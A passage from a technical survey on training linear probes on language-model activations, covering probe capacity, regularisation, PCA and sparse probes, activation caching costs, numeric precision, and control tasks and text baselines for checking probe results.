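wᵀhᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

These are n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, a solution exists for every choice of labels. General position means that no d + 1 of the points lie on one hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. For example, in a plane, no three points lie on one line.

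The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. Out of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points in general position, the number that a linear classifier with a bias can produce is

2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)]

Three points in a plane have 8 labellings, and a straight line can produce all of them. Four points have 16 labellings, and the formula shows that a line can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of them. For the four inputs of the XOR network, the two missing labellings are XOR and its opposite. With 2(d + 1) points, which is six in a plane, a line can produce exactly half of the labellings.

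The drop around that halfway point is steep in high dimensions. At width 4,096, a probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples, about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 examples, half for 8,194, and about 1% for 8,400.

With 2,000 examples at width 4,096, a common situation, a researcher could replace the labels with coin flips and still find a probe with 100% training accuracy. The same holds for any number of classes. This can happen in image networks even with large datasets, since a layer can have two million features and ImageNet's usual training set has only about 1.28 million pictures.

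Testing on held-out examples shows whether a probe has merely memorised its training labels, since a probe trained on coin-flip labels will get only about half of those examples right. But with real labels, a low test score could mean either that the layer doesn't hold the information in linear form or that 2,000 examples were too few to pick out the right probe. Those examples give 2,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns, which leaves 2,097 dimensions of freedom, so infinitely many probes fit the training set perfectly and make different predictions on new examples.

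37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally probable, though real labellings never are. This is a fair objection to using the count to predict test error, since a label such as "plural" may follow one strong direction in the activations, and a few dozen examples can then be enough at any width. But the count still shows that a perfect training score is no evidence of such a direction when n is below d + 1.

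Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate what the extra features do to the error on new data. They study linear regression on m features and n examples, with normally distributed inputs and no regularisation. The training error is zero once m exceeds n. The noise in the labels, along with any signal in the features left out, adds to the error on new examples in proportion to

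m/(n − m) if m < n, and n/(m − n) if m > n

With 2,000 examples, this factor is 0.03 for 64 features, 19 for 1,900 features and 0.95 for 4,096 features. It is largest when the number of features is close to the number of examples, because the probe then has just enough freedom to fit the noise and can do so only with extreme coefficients. With more features than that, the factor falls again, a pattern known as double descent. But the examples no longer determine a unique probe, so the probe also misses part of the real signal.

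### What regularisation changes

The usual fix is to add a penalty to the loss, most often a constant times the sum of the squared weights (L2 or ridge regularisation). The penalty ensures that there is a single best set of weights. Without it, a probe that separates its training examples perfectly has no best set, because doubling all the weights always lowers the cross-entropy further.

The penalty leaves the number of parameters at 4,097 but makes some of them nearly unusable. In the regression that Njaradi and colleagues analyse, it multiplies the signal the probe recovers along each principal direction of the activations by

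v/(v + ρ)

where v is the variance of the training activations in that direction and ρ is the strength of the penalty. With ρ = 0.1, a direction with variance 10 keeps 99% of its signal and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. Suppose the activations have 50 directions of the first kind and 1,900 of the second. Adding up the factors gives 222, so the probe has roughly the freedom of 222 coefficients instead of 1,950. It can no longer match 2,000 coin flips, since that would take large coefficients on the directions with little variance. If the real label depends on one of those directions, however, the penalty suppresses it too.

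Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 binary classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a text message is spam. They used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has a width of 3,584, and trained on at most 1,024 examples, so every probe could have memorised its training set. They compared logistic regression with an L2 penalty against four alternatives, including a small neural network and a probe on a reduced set of features, and tuned each on validation data. The penalised probe on the full activation most often had the highest test AUROC. A probe can therefore work well with more features than examples, as long as the researcher tunes the penalty.

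### Keeping the principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of features directly. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The researcher keeps the first m of these and trains the probe on them. Unlike a learned projection, PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't memorise them. A binary probe on 64 components has 65 parameters, and by Cover's count it can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings of 2,000 examples.

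PCA does little to reduce storage, because the m × d projection must be stored too. For a binary probe, the projection and the probe can be multiplied together after training, but the result is an ordinary probe with one coefficient per original feature.

The number of components needed depends on the label. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), 64 components gave nearly the same AUROC as the full width for probes whose direction is the difference between the two class averages. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the accuracy at the best layer for each label stayed within five percentage points between 4 and 64 components.

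PCA can keep most of the variance and still miss the label's direction, because it ranks directions by how much the activations vary, not by what that variation means. *H-Probes* (2026), for example, tests for the structure of a tree in the activations of a model that is finding paths through that tree. Ten components held about 90% of the variance in most layers, yet the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values improved substantially between 10 and 50 components. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used 128 components, which kept only 52.7% of the variance of its 10,752 features, but that alone doesn't show whether anything useful was lost.

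The best number of components also depends on the number of labelled examples. Njaradi and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia, a family of open language models, with probes that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. With 2,000 examples, an intermediate number of components was best, especially for models that had trained for longer. With all 67,349 examples, accuracy kept rising as components were added, up to the full width. With around 100 examples, the best number was high again, and it varied between runs.

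Probes work best with fewer components when the training labels are noisy. When Njaradi and colleagues replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, the best number of components for the smallest Pythia model, averaged over nine tasks, fell from 185 to 99 out of 512.

In these experiments a well-chosen number of components did at least as well as the full width, which seems to conflict with the result on 113 datasets, where PCA was one of the alternatives that the penalised probe beat most often. One explanation is that cutting components helps in fewer situations as the ridge penalty gets stronger, as Njaradi and colleagues show. PCA keeps some directions whole and drops the rest, while the penalty shrinks them gradually, so their effects largely overlap. Kantamneni and colleagues also used PCA without a penalty and with at most 100 components, which may have hurt its performance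 on some labels. For a probe on one token, a tuned L2 penalty on the full vector is the better default, and PCA is more useful when there are tens of thousands of features or training is unstable.

### Sparse probes

A k-sparse probe uses at most k of the original features and sets all other coefficients to zero, so a binary one has k + 1 parameters. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained such probes for more than 100 properties of text on seven Pythia models.

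Choosing the features is the hard part, because there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to pick 10 out of 4,096, far too many to try. A quick method ranks the features by how much their averages differ between the two classes and keeps the top k. Gurnee and colleagues also used a slower method that trains a probe on many features, drops those with the smallest coefficients, retrains and repeats. For small k, they could run an algorithm that provably finds the best set.

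The k + 1 coefficients of a k-sparse probe have too little capacity to memorise, but choosing which k features to use adds capacity. Take ten examples, five of each class, and a feature with random values. The chance that some threshold on the feature separates the classes perfectly is 2/252, or 1 in 126. Among 4,096 independent random features, about 32 will do so by luck, and a 1-sparse probe needs only one. With 40 examples, the chance is negligible. Sparse probes therefore need enough examples and a held-out test set.

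They also need individually meaningful features. Gurnee and colleagues probed the neurons inside a transformer's layers, just after the nonlinear function, which acts on each entry separately and so favors storing each property in a single entry. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether a text is Python code, while early layers spread many properties over combinations of neurons. The residual stream has no such function. Rotating all its vectors and adjusting the matrices that read and write them would leave the model's output unchanged, so Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect sparsity there.

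One attempt to get around this uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer vector. Most of the vector's entries, called latents, are zero, and the hope is that each latent stands for one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 16 or 128 latents out of as many as a million. These probes beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of datasets, and on almost all datasets the score rose as the probes used more latents.

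A very small probe can mislead. In one example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

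## Collecting activations from a very large model and training the probe

A binary probe on Llama-3.1-405B trains in seconds, but the model must first run over every training text. With activation caching, researchers run the model over the data only once, save the activations they need and train every probe on the saved copy.

### Running the model once

The work has five steps:

1. Load the model and freeze its weights.
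2. Attach a hook to each layer of interest. A hook is a short function that the software calls whenever that layer produces its output.
3. Run every text through the model once, in batches.
4. Inside the hook, pick out the vectors at the chosen token positions and write them to disk with an identifier for the text.
5. Train as many probes as needed from the files.

Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but read about 6,000 a second from a hard drive. At those speeds, one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures takes 3.6 hours through the network and 3.6 minutes from disk. A probe that needs 20 passes would take 71 hours without cached activations and under 5 hours with them. A second probe on the same layer would need only another 71 minutes.

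The hooks in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) "clone and detach" each activation. Cloning copies it, because the software may later overwrite the original. Detaching separates the copy from the record of operations that the software keeps for computing gradients, which would otherwise fill the memory. The paper attaches hooks to the output of the whole layer and to the output of its attention part, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream. Both vectors have the same width, so a probe can be trained on the wrong one without causing an error message.

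Padding causes a similar silent mistake. The software fills up the shorter texts in a batch with meaningless tokens. If these go on the right, the last position of a short text is padding. Khatri (2026, *Same Probe, Different Numbers*) padded on the left so that the last position always held the last real token. When averaging over tokens, the hook should skip padding and special markers. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a project that collected activations from Google's Gemma 2 models, left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. For the chat version, it also left out the fixed opening of the user's turn, where activations are much larger than elsewhere and could dominate an average.

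### What it costs on a 405-billion-parameter model

The storage needed is the product of five numbers:

texts × tokens kept per text × layers × width × bytes per number

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama-3.1-405B a width of 16,384 and 126 layers. At two bytes per number, the sizes are:

| What the researcher saves | Storage |
|---|---|
| One token, one layer | 33 kB |
| One token, all layers | 4.1 MB |
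| 10,000 texts, one vector each, one layer | 328 MB |
| 10,000 texts, one vector each, all layers | 41 GB |
| 10,000 texts of 500 tokens, every token, one layer | 164 GB |
| 10,000 texts of 500 tokens, every token, all layers | 20.6 TB |

A sweep over all 126 layers at the last token therefore fits on a laptop, as does a sweep with mean pooling if the hook computes the average before saving it. But trying another token position then means running the model again. Keeping the last 64 positions is a compromise that takes 21 GB per layer.

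The usual estimate for the compute is two operations per parameter per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. (Comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers adds less than 1% for texts this short.) For 5 million tokens this gives

2 × 405 billion × 5 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The weights take 810 GB at two bytes each, and a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has only 640 GB. Meta's researchers therefore ran the model on 16 GPUs in two machines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports about 400 trillion operations per second on each GPU during training. Sixteen GPUs at that speed would process the 10,000 texts in about 11 minutes. A research script with small batches will be slower, but even at a tenth of the speed it would finish in under two hours. Saving all the activations can take longer than computing them, since writing 20.6 TB to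 a disk at 1 GB per second takes 5.7 hours.

Training a probe on 10,000 saved vectors takes about four operations per vector entry in each pass over the data, or 6.6 × 10¹⁰ operations for 100 passes. The forward pass takes about 60 million times as many. A researcher who already knows which layer to use can stop the forward pass there, which saves about a third of its operations for layer 84 of 126.

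These estimates are for existing texts. If the label concerns the model's own answers, the model must first generate them one token at a time, which uses the GPUs far less efficiently. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) collected activations from 11 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while they solved problems in programming, mathematics and logic. It saved activations from only five evenly spaced layers per model, at every tenth token. The models have between 28 and 64 layers, so saving every layer at every token would have taken 56 to 128 times as much space.

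### Storing or recomputing

Storage becomes expensive when there are many tokens, as with sparse autoencoders, which need activations from billions of them. For *Gemma Scope*, the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB, at four bytes per number. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, involved storing about 110 petabytes.

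Even at that scale, *Gemma Scope* calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. *Llama Scope* (2024) instead generated activations during training, so a single GPU was enough to train an autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter model. Saving them first would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 MB per second. But training several autoencoders on the same layer this way means recomputing the same activations.

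Recomputing activations makes sense when disks are small or slow, or when the researcher knows every setting in advance and will train only once. Neither condition usually applies to linear probes, because their datasets are thousands of times smaller and a researcher typically trains dozens of probes to compare layers and penalties.

### Fitting the probe

The entries of an activation vector can differ greatly in scale. Suppose two entries are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 100 and the other a standard deviation of 1. To have the same effect on the score, the first needs a coefficient 100 times smaller, so its L2 penalty is 10,000 times smaller. A probe trained with this penalty will therefore rely mostly on the first entry, only because its scale is larger.

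Standardising removes this bias. For each entry j, the researcher computes the mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ over the training set and replaces xⱼ with (xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ. The validation and test sets must use the same mⱼ and sⱼ, because recomputing them would leak information about those sets into the probe's inputs. After training, dividing each coefficient by sⱼ and adjusting the intercept gives a probe that works directly on raw activations, so standardising adds no computation when the probe is used.

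One disadvantage of standardising is that it magnifies entries that hardly vary, which may hold mostly rounding noise. *Gemma Scope* instead divides all the activations at a layer by one number, so that their average squared length is 1. Activation lengths can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, and this scaling makes the layers comparable while preserving the proportions between entries.

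**Logistic regression** is the standard way to fit a binary probe. With labels y of +1 or −1, it minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss and the second is the L2 penalty. The researcher tries several values of λ, usually powers of ten, and keeps the one that works best on the validation set. Khatri used early stopping instead, ending training once the validation loss had not improved for 10 passes over the data. This also keeps the coefficients small, but training ends before reaching the minimum, so the starting values and step size can affect the result even though the problem is convex.

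**Difference of class means** needs no optimisation at all. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, the probe is

w = μ₁ − μ₀, b = −wᵀ(μ₁ + μ₀)/2

The bias puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The method needs only a running total and a count for each class, so a hook can compute them without saving any activations. It is a good choice with a few dozen labels because it has little room to overfit, but it ignores correlations between entries.

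**Linear discriminant analysis** (LDA) corrects for those correlations. It uses

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other classifier is more accurate on average.

Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in the first entry and not at all in the second. Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference of means uses only the first entry and classifies 84% of examples correctly when the classes are the same size. LDA gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.9). Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry cancels most of the noise in the first and raises accuracy to 99%.

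Σ is hard to estimate. At width 16,384 it has 268 million entries, and an estimate from 10,000 examples has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. With full shrinkage, LDA becomes the difference of means. LDA is therefore most useful when there are many more examples than features, such as after reducing the activations to 64 principal components.

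For most work, logistic regression with a tuned penalty is the best default. It doesn't assume normal distributions, and examples far on the correct side of the boundary barely affect it, whereas they can shift a class average considerably. As the penalty λ grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference of means, so tuning λ also covers something close to that method. In a comparison on 113 datasets by Kantamneni and colleagues, penalised logistic regression was most often the best method.

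### The procedure in pseudocode

The following version reads the last token and chooses both the layer and the penalty on validation data:

```
split texts into train, validation and test, keeping related texts together
load the model and freeze its weights
attach a hook to every layer in LAYERS

for each batch of texts:
    run the model on the batch, without gradients
    for each layer in LAYERS:
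        save a copy of the activation at the last real token

for each layer in LAYERS:
    m, s = mean and standard deviation of each entry over train
    x = (activations - m) / s
    for penalty in 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100:
        probe = logistic_regression(x[train], labels[train], penalty)
        score[layer, penalty] = AUROC(probe, x[validation])

pick the layer and penalty with the highest score
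compute the AUROC of that probe on test, once
store the probe with m, s, layer, model version, batch size and precision
```

Training seven probes on each of the 126 layers of Llama-3.1-405B produces 882 probes. Training all of them for 100 passes over 10,000 texts takes about 1/70,000 of the compute needed to run those texts through the model once.

### Models too large for one machine

Few academic groups can run a model that needs 16 large GPUs, and this limits which models they study. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open models existed.

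A group that has the GPUs must divide the model among them. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so the GPU that holds a layer has that layer's complete activation vector. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix over several GPUs, so a hook on one GPU may capture only part of a vector. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built hooks into models split this way, with up to 70 billion parameters on four 48-gigabyte GPUs. At each step of generation, their system records only the newest token's vector at each layer, because the model has already processed the earlier tokens. The vectors for 1,500 tokens, at width 8,192 and 80 layers, take up 1.97 GB, or about 5.9 GB if the researcher also keeps the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts.

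Researchers without such hardware can send their code to a machine that already has the model loaded. With the Python library NNsight, a researcher marks the activations to save, using much the same code as for a local model. If the researcher sets `remote=True`, NNsight writes these instructions to a file and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service. NDIF runs the instructions on its own copy of the model and returns only the marked values. For Llama-3.1-405B, it also handles splitting the weights over many GPUs. Many users share one copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for hundreds of gigabytes of weights to load.

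Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the model on a researcher's own share of a computing cluster. Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay. In their tests, which replaced activations instead of saving them for probes, NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters and up. They also compared NDIF with Petals, in which volunteers' computers each hold some of the layers. Petals was about as fast for ordinary use but much slower for experiments that change activations, because the activations must travel to the user's computer and back.

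At 60 MB per second, the network speed in the Petals comparison, downloading 328 MB takes about 5 seconds, 164 GB takes 45 minutes and 20.6 TB takes 4 days. It's therefore better to select or average the tokens on the server before downloading. NNsight can also run a training loop there, so that only the finished probe has to be downloaded.

NDIF hosts only some models, so a researcher should check the current list before planning an experiment. It also can't provide activations from models whose weights are secret. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can read those activations.

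### When the numbers change slightly

A probe trained on saved activations may later be used on activations computed with a different batch size or number format. The same text can then produce slightly different activations because the rounding differs. For example, GPU software often adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can change the rounded sum. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

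Khatri tested whether this matters by training 768 probes, a third of them linear and the rest small neural networks, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe on activations computed in one format at batch size 4, then tested it at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 in float32 (four bytes), bfloat16 and float16 (another two-byte format). The probes read either the last token of the prompt or the 5th, 10th or 20th token that the model generated.

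At the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. A second test ran the same probe on the same examples from two differently configured runs and counted how many individual verdicts changed:

| Token the probe reads | Average change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts that changed | Where both runs generated the same tokens | Where they generated different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
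| Last prompt token | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two at the prompt and nine at the 20th token, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched from the first class to the second and 6,813 switched the other way, so accuracy hardly moved. AUROC was just as insensitive, changing by at most 0.05 points on a 100-point scale.

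The last two columns show that rounding rarely changes a verdict directly. Most changes occur because rounding makes the model pick a different next token when two are almost equally likely, and the text then diverges. Changing only the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts and at least one of the first 20 tokens for 25%. In float32, changing the batch size altered no tokens and none of 201,960 verdicts.

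The result is reassuring for probes on prompts. For probes on generated text, Khatri recommends either using software whose results don't depend on batch size or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe. The second option works well with caching because the stored text and activations then always match. The evidence comes from small models, small batches and two fairly easy tasks. Harder tasks leave more examples close to the probe's decision boundary, so more classifications would probably change.

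A number format can also make saved activations unusable. The largest number float16 can represent is 65,504, and Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded it. At three of the four depths, every saved vector consisted of invalid values, and Khatri had to discard all the float16 results for this model. It's worth checking saved files for such values before training on them.

### Reusing a probe on a new model

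Replacing the model is a much larger change than switching its number format. A probe's coefficients are fitted to one model's activation vectors, and a new model will arrange its information differently and may have a different width. The researcher normally has to collect new activations and train a new probe.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) presents a way to avoid some of this work. Bakker and Louizos choose a fixed set of texts called anchors, 300 in most experiments, and join the activations from all layers into one long vector for each text. They describe any new text by the 300 angles between its vector and those of the anchors. A probe trained on these angles has 300 inputs whatever the model's width. To use the probe on another model, a researcher has to run the anchors through that model but doesn't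 need to collect new labels. For Llama-3.1-405B, the anchors' activations would take up 1.2 GB.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probe's margin above chance in AUROC, but the share varied by task. For predicting the correct answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.959. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, which keeps 58% of the margin above chance. Bakker and Louizos also found that transfer can fail even when a probe trained directly on the new model would work well. Checking whether the old probe works therefore still requires a small labelled sample from the new model.

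## Checking that a high score is not the probe's own doing

We can't tell from the score alone why a probe classifies 97% of held-out examples correctly. The layer may encode the property in a form the probe can read. A probe with enough capacity could also learn the task itself from whatever information about the input the layer retains. Or the label may be predictable from something simpler in the data, such as a word that appears only in positive examples.

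### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on meaningless labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, an older language model whose layers produce vectors of width 1,024. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a standard collection of English sentences. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn to tag the word "walk" as a verb without picking up anything about its role in the sentence.

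For their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "walk" gets the tag "adjective", it is labelled an adjective in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Most of the words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorises the tags can score well on new sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

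The other task was to find the word on which a given word depends grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. The control version randomly assigns each distinct word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and keeps that choice in every sentence. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a learned matrix and then by the other word's vector.

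| Probe | Parts of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependencies | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the task with random tags. It also increases the probe's size from about 46,000 parameters to 1.07 million. The linear probe can learn random tags too, and got 71.2% of them right.

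Researchers often limited their probes with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, but here it lowered the selectivity of the two-layer part-of-speech probe from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising the one-layer probe's selectivity to 16.6 while lowering its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe there relies more on a word's identity than on its grammatical role.

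### When random labels don't test anything

A control task measures memorisation only if the training and test data share something the probe can memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probed Pythia models for statistics of short word sequences and put different sequences in the training and test sets. Nothing the control probe memorised could help it on the test set, and it did worse than predicting the average, so selectivity came out higher than the real score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, leaves out control tasks because its training and test sets share no words.

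The same problem affects labels for whole texts. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in an image benchmark a random answer from A to D and reran its probes. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer and below 10 points at another position. But the probes were tested on questions they hadn't trained on, and learning the random answer to one question doesn't help a probe predict the answer to another. Control accuracy should therefore be near 25% for a probe of any capacity, which makes selectivity little more than accuracy minus chance.

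A better control assigns random labels by something that recurs across examples, such as position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by identifying only a state's position in the text. One control tests for this by giving all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat this shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they were detecting more than position.

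A model may encode a property even when selectivity for it is negative. In the Pythia study, selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies rose steadily during training but stayed negative, because these properties depend on context and are harder for a probe to learn than one fixed label per word.

High selectivity, which Barez and colleagues describe as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, can also result from a fault in the data. If every harmful request in a dataset contains the word "bomb", a probe that detects only this word will score highly on the real labels and poorly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. Control tasks test the probe's capacity, so faults in the data need other checks.

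### Untrained networks and word embeddings

Running the probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from training. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through an untrained layer, which mixes in some context while leaving the words easy to recognise. A linear probe on this layer reached 96.3% for parts of speech, close to the 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Its selectivity was lower, at 20.6 against 31.4, which suggests that it relied more on word identity. For dependencies, the probe reached 79.9% on the untrained layer, against 89.7% on ELMo's trained first layer.

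*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights: a simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. The paper proposes a statistical test that runs the same analysis on many randomised copies of a network and compares their scores with the trained network's. If none of 100 copies scores as high as the trained network, the p-value is 1/101, or about 1%.

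Control labels reuse the cached activations, but each randomised copy of the labels needs its own pass over the data. At the earlier estimate of 11 minutes per pass for Llama-3.1-405B, 100 copies would take about 18 hours. A few copies are enough to show whether the gap is large.

A cheaper baseline is a word embedding, a vector that is the same for a word in every context. In a transformer these vectors are the input to the first layer, so collecting them costs next to nothing. Pimentel and colleagues measure what the context adds with a quantity they call the gain:

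gain = H(T | word embedding) − H(T | activation)

Each H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label T once the vector is known, estimated from a probe's cross-entropy. For the type of dependency between two English words, such as subject or object, the uncertainty without any vector is 4.48 bits. Most of this label can be predicted from the words alone, since fastText word embeddings reduce the uncertainty to 1.00 bit. BERT's activations reduce it to 0.45 bits, so their gain over fastText is 0.55 bits, or 12% of the original uncertainty. English had the largest gain of the eleven languages tested, and the gain in Turkish was 1.2%.

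### Classifiers that receive only the text

A classifier trained on the raw text catches cues that a control task misses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) has a good method for building one. It trains logistic regressions on the same data folds as its probes, which detect unsafe prompts. The regressions use counts of single words, of words and word pairs, or of sequences of three to five characters, with less weight on items that occur in most prompts. Another baseline uses only the prompt's length. The paper compares its probes with the best of these baselines, which is the character classifier.

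Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied this kind of check to four well-known studies of language models. He calls the score of the simple classifier the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The table gives accuracies, except for the locations, where the score is R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain.

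| What the probe predicts | What the simple classifier receives | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | Letter sequences in the place name | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty | Who placed each disc, ignoring later flips | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: mine, yours or empty | The same | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Letter and word sequences | 0.49 | 0.97 |
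| A user's age, gender, education and social status | Word sequences in the conversation | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The ceiling for Othello is 1, because the moves determine the board. The black-and-white probe recovers (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −30% of the gap between 0.80 and 1, while the "mine and yours" probe recovers more than 90%. The claim about truth also holds up, but only because the probes were tested on a different kind of statement from the one they were trained on. When Garg trained and tested the text classifier on number comparisons, it scored 0.97–0.99 by itself.

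A high floor doesn't show that a layer lacks the property. The conversations in the last row came from role-play written to reveal the user's attributes, and Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents those attributes. The floor also depends on the classifier used to set it. A language model computes its activations from the text alone, so a strong enough text classifier could match any probe. The baseline therefore has to be simple, and choosing one means deciding what counts as a trivial way to predict the label.

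### When a probe fails on new data

The same weakness can make a safety probe useless outside its own dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier based on word counts also scored above 95% in most cases.

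The probes then did badly on new datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27B was trained on ordinary instructions and forbidden questions. It flagged none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because the probe flagged harmless requests in another new dataset more often, at 10.2%. It had probably learned to distinguish questions from instructions.

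Wang and colleagues tested this idea by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the requests, the figure rose to 83–100% on the two datasets tested. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

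Wang and colleagues conclude that probes of this kind mainly capture shallow patterns. The evidence supports this for probes trained on these datasets, in which the form of a request was enough to predict the label. It is weaker evidence about what the models represent, because the probes could fit the training data without using whether a request was harmful. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same form would have required the probes to use that information.

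Some probes pass this check. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe with a learned weighting of the tokens and a word-statistics classifier on the same synthetic conversations, then tested both on other datasets. The probe did significantly better. A text baseline is most informative on new data like this, where cues peculiar to the training set no longer help.

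### Minimum description length

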